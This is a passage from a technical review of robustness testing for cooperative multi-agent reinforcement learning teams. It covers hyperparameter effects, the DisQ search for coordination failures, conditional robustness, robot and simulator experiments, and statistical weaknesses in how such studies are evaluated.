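| **Early stopping** | Helped | Helped |
| **PopArt switched off** | Helped | Helped |
| **GAE switched off** | Helped | Harmed |
| **Leaky ReLU** | Helped | Harmed slightly |
| **One network for all agents** | Harmed | Helped if agents were alike |
| **More exploration** | Helped MAPPO and HAPPO | Mixed |

PopArt rescales the values the critic learns. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines rewards and predictions over several steps to estimate whether an action was better than expected. Leaky ReLU is a rule for computing the output of a network's units, and it gives a small nonzero output where the more common ReLU gives zero.

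The best settings also depend on the task. GAE and PopArt greatly improved MAPPO's control of simulated bodies but made little difference in StarCraft. Having agents share one network helped in StarCraft and traffic tasks, where they have similar jobs, but it may also give them all the same weakness.

The best settings for each task improved nominal return by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and recovery by 60.3%. Applying the same settings to ERNIE, which makes policies less sensitive to small changes, improved its robustness by 65.8%. A new defence with well-chosen settings can therefore beat an older one with default settings even if the defence itself adds nothing.

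These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using nominal return, robustness and recovery, the same three scores they then reported. They also used these scores for early stopping, saving the version of the team with the highest sum. By that sum, the saved version can't do worse than the final one. Early stopping raised robustness by 13.6% on average. Testing with new kinds of disturbance would show how much of that gain is real.

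### Failures of a healthy team

A team can also fail when nobody attacks it and nothing breaks, because its members never learned to coordinate in some situations. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for starting states that lead to such failures. Their method, DisQ, works with agents that each have their own Q-values and a shared reward. Such agents should expect about the same return from the same state, so disagreement is a warning sign. DisQ measures it by adding up the differences between all pairs of agents:

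D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|

If three agents' estimates are 100, 90 and 20, for example, D is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. DisQ first measures D in 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold above about 90% of the measured values. It then runs an episode only if D at the starting state exceeds the threshold. The candidate starting states can be random or come from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting states with the lowest rewards.

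Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its reward is in roughly the lowest 5% of those seen in random testing. They allowed each method 1,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 25 times. The table shows, for four of the 16 cases, the percentage of executed episodes that failed.

| Task and training | Random testing | Genetic search | Genetic search with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker and listener, separate networks** | 5.0 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
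| **Two agents covering landmarks, separate networks** | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| **Three agents covering landmarks, shared network** | 5.0 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| **Knight and wizard against zombies, separate networks** | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

In the first task, a speaker must tell a listener which landmark to visit. Genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ improved failure detection in most of the 16 cases, but with three agents and a shared network it discarded many of the starting states that genetic search had correctly identified. It made no useful difference in the zombie game, where the agents' initial positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward.

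DisQ also misses disagreements that arise after the starting state. When two agents with separate networks had to cover landmarks, 22% of failures began with a large gap, 60% developed one during the episode and 18% never had one. The method also needs well-trained Q-functions. With partly trained agents that shared a network, choosing random starting states with a large gap sometimes found fewer failures than choosing them regardless of the gap.

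A low reward doesn't prove that coordination failed, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. One agent may have acted badly. For the two agents with separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of the failures and 22% of the other episodes, which suggests that poor coordination was often involved. Agents may also disagree harmlessly because the speaker knows the goal and the listener doesn't. A useful comparison would be to select states where the agents predict a low return, whether or not they disagree.

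Such failures complicate tests with compromised agents, because a team may lose from a bad starting state regardless of the attack. Running each starting state twice, with and without the fault, separates the two causes. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots on long tasks, uses pairs of this kind to define conditional robustness:

tasks completed in both runs / tasks completed in the run without a fault

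Suppose team A completes 90 of 100 tasks without a fault and 72 of those 90 with one, while team B completes 20 without a fault and 18 of those 20 with one. Team B has the higher conditional robustness, at 90% against 80%, but completes only a quarter as many tasks under the fault. Conditional robustness is therefore useful only alongside the ordinary success rate.

### Robots, power grids and language models

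Adversarial minority influence was tested on ten small e-puck2 robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One robot then followed the attacker's policy, and each attack had ten trials. On a score that rises with the distances between robots, adversarial minority influence averaged 5.43 higher than the best earlier attack, a statistically significant difference. It was also the only attack that drew a healthy robot away from the main group. These results compare attacks with one another and don't show what share of its nominal return the team lost. MIR3, a defence, was also tested on physical robots in a similar gathering task.

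The power and traffic results come from simulators. Li and colleagues call their environments "real-world" because the simulated hands and quadrotors match physical machines and the other simulators draw on real data. Their voltage tasks cover networks with 6, 22 and 38 controllers. Their traffic tasks use an artificial grid of 25 junctions and two scenarios in which vehicles follow a leader. The traffic simulator also includes the road network of Monaco, but they left it out because its junctions differ in their observations and available actions. Murimi's tests of compromised traffic lights also used simulated grids. Neither study shows how a team would perform on an operating power grid or road network, where a fault can also affect equipment and people outside the model.

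*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in tasks where individual and common interests partly conflict. It measures how far each group's performance falls under a disruption and how well it recovers, and finds a clear gap between the two. The GPT-4 agents rely on a framework for planning, reflection and memory, so the results are weak evidence about language models that learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning. None of the studies described here tests a team of such models with a compromised member.

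### Common weaknesses of the tests

Most of the results are based on only a few training runs. Mguni and colleagues used three, and many other studies used five. If one training run in five produces a fragile team, a set of five runs will include no fragile teams about a third of the time.

Each run's score may also be noisy. Qu and colleagues evaluated their StarCraft teams on 32 episodes at a time, with five random seeds. For a team that wins half its battles, the standard error of a single 32-episode evaluation is about 9 percentage points. Picking the best of many such evaluations inflates the score. If a team's true win rate stays at 50% across 20 saved versions, the best of their 20 scores will be about 66% on average. For a fair test, researchers would choose the version on one set of episodes and report its score on another.

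Most tests also use small teams, often with ten agents or fewer, and many allow only one agent to fail. Results may change when more fail. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two attacks on foraging and warehouse teams. In some tasks, one attack did more damage than the other when every agent was hit, but less when only a few were. Testers therefore can't assume that the worst attack on a whole team is also the worst attack on part of it.

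It also matters which agent fails. In one of the StarCraft battles used to test IBAL, Lee and colleagues disabled the team's only healing unit. The wounded units fell back, the healthier ones held the front, and the team sometimes attacked the enemy's healer first to offset the loss. A team of eight identical marines needs to reorganise less when it loses one. An average over randomly chosen victims can hide this difference, so researchers should also report the result for each agent that might fail.

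Finally, tests usually apply one kind of disturbance at a time, as Li and colleagues did with all 13 of theirs. But a damaged robot may lose a camera and a motor together. A team that copes well with bad observations doesn't reliably cope well with bad actions, so separate scores for the two can't predict how the team will handle both at once.
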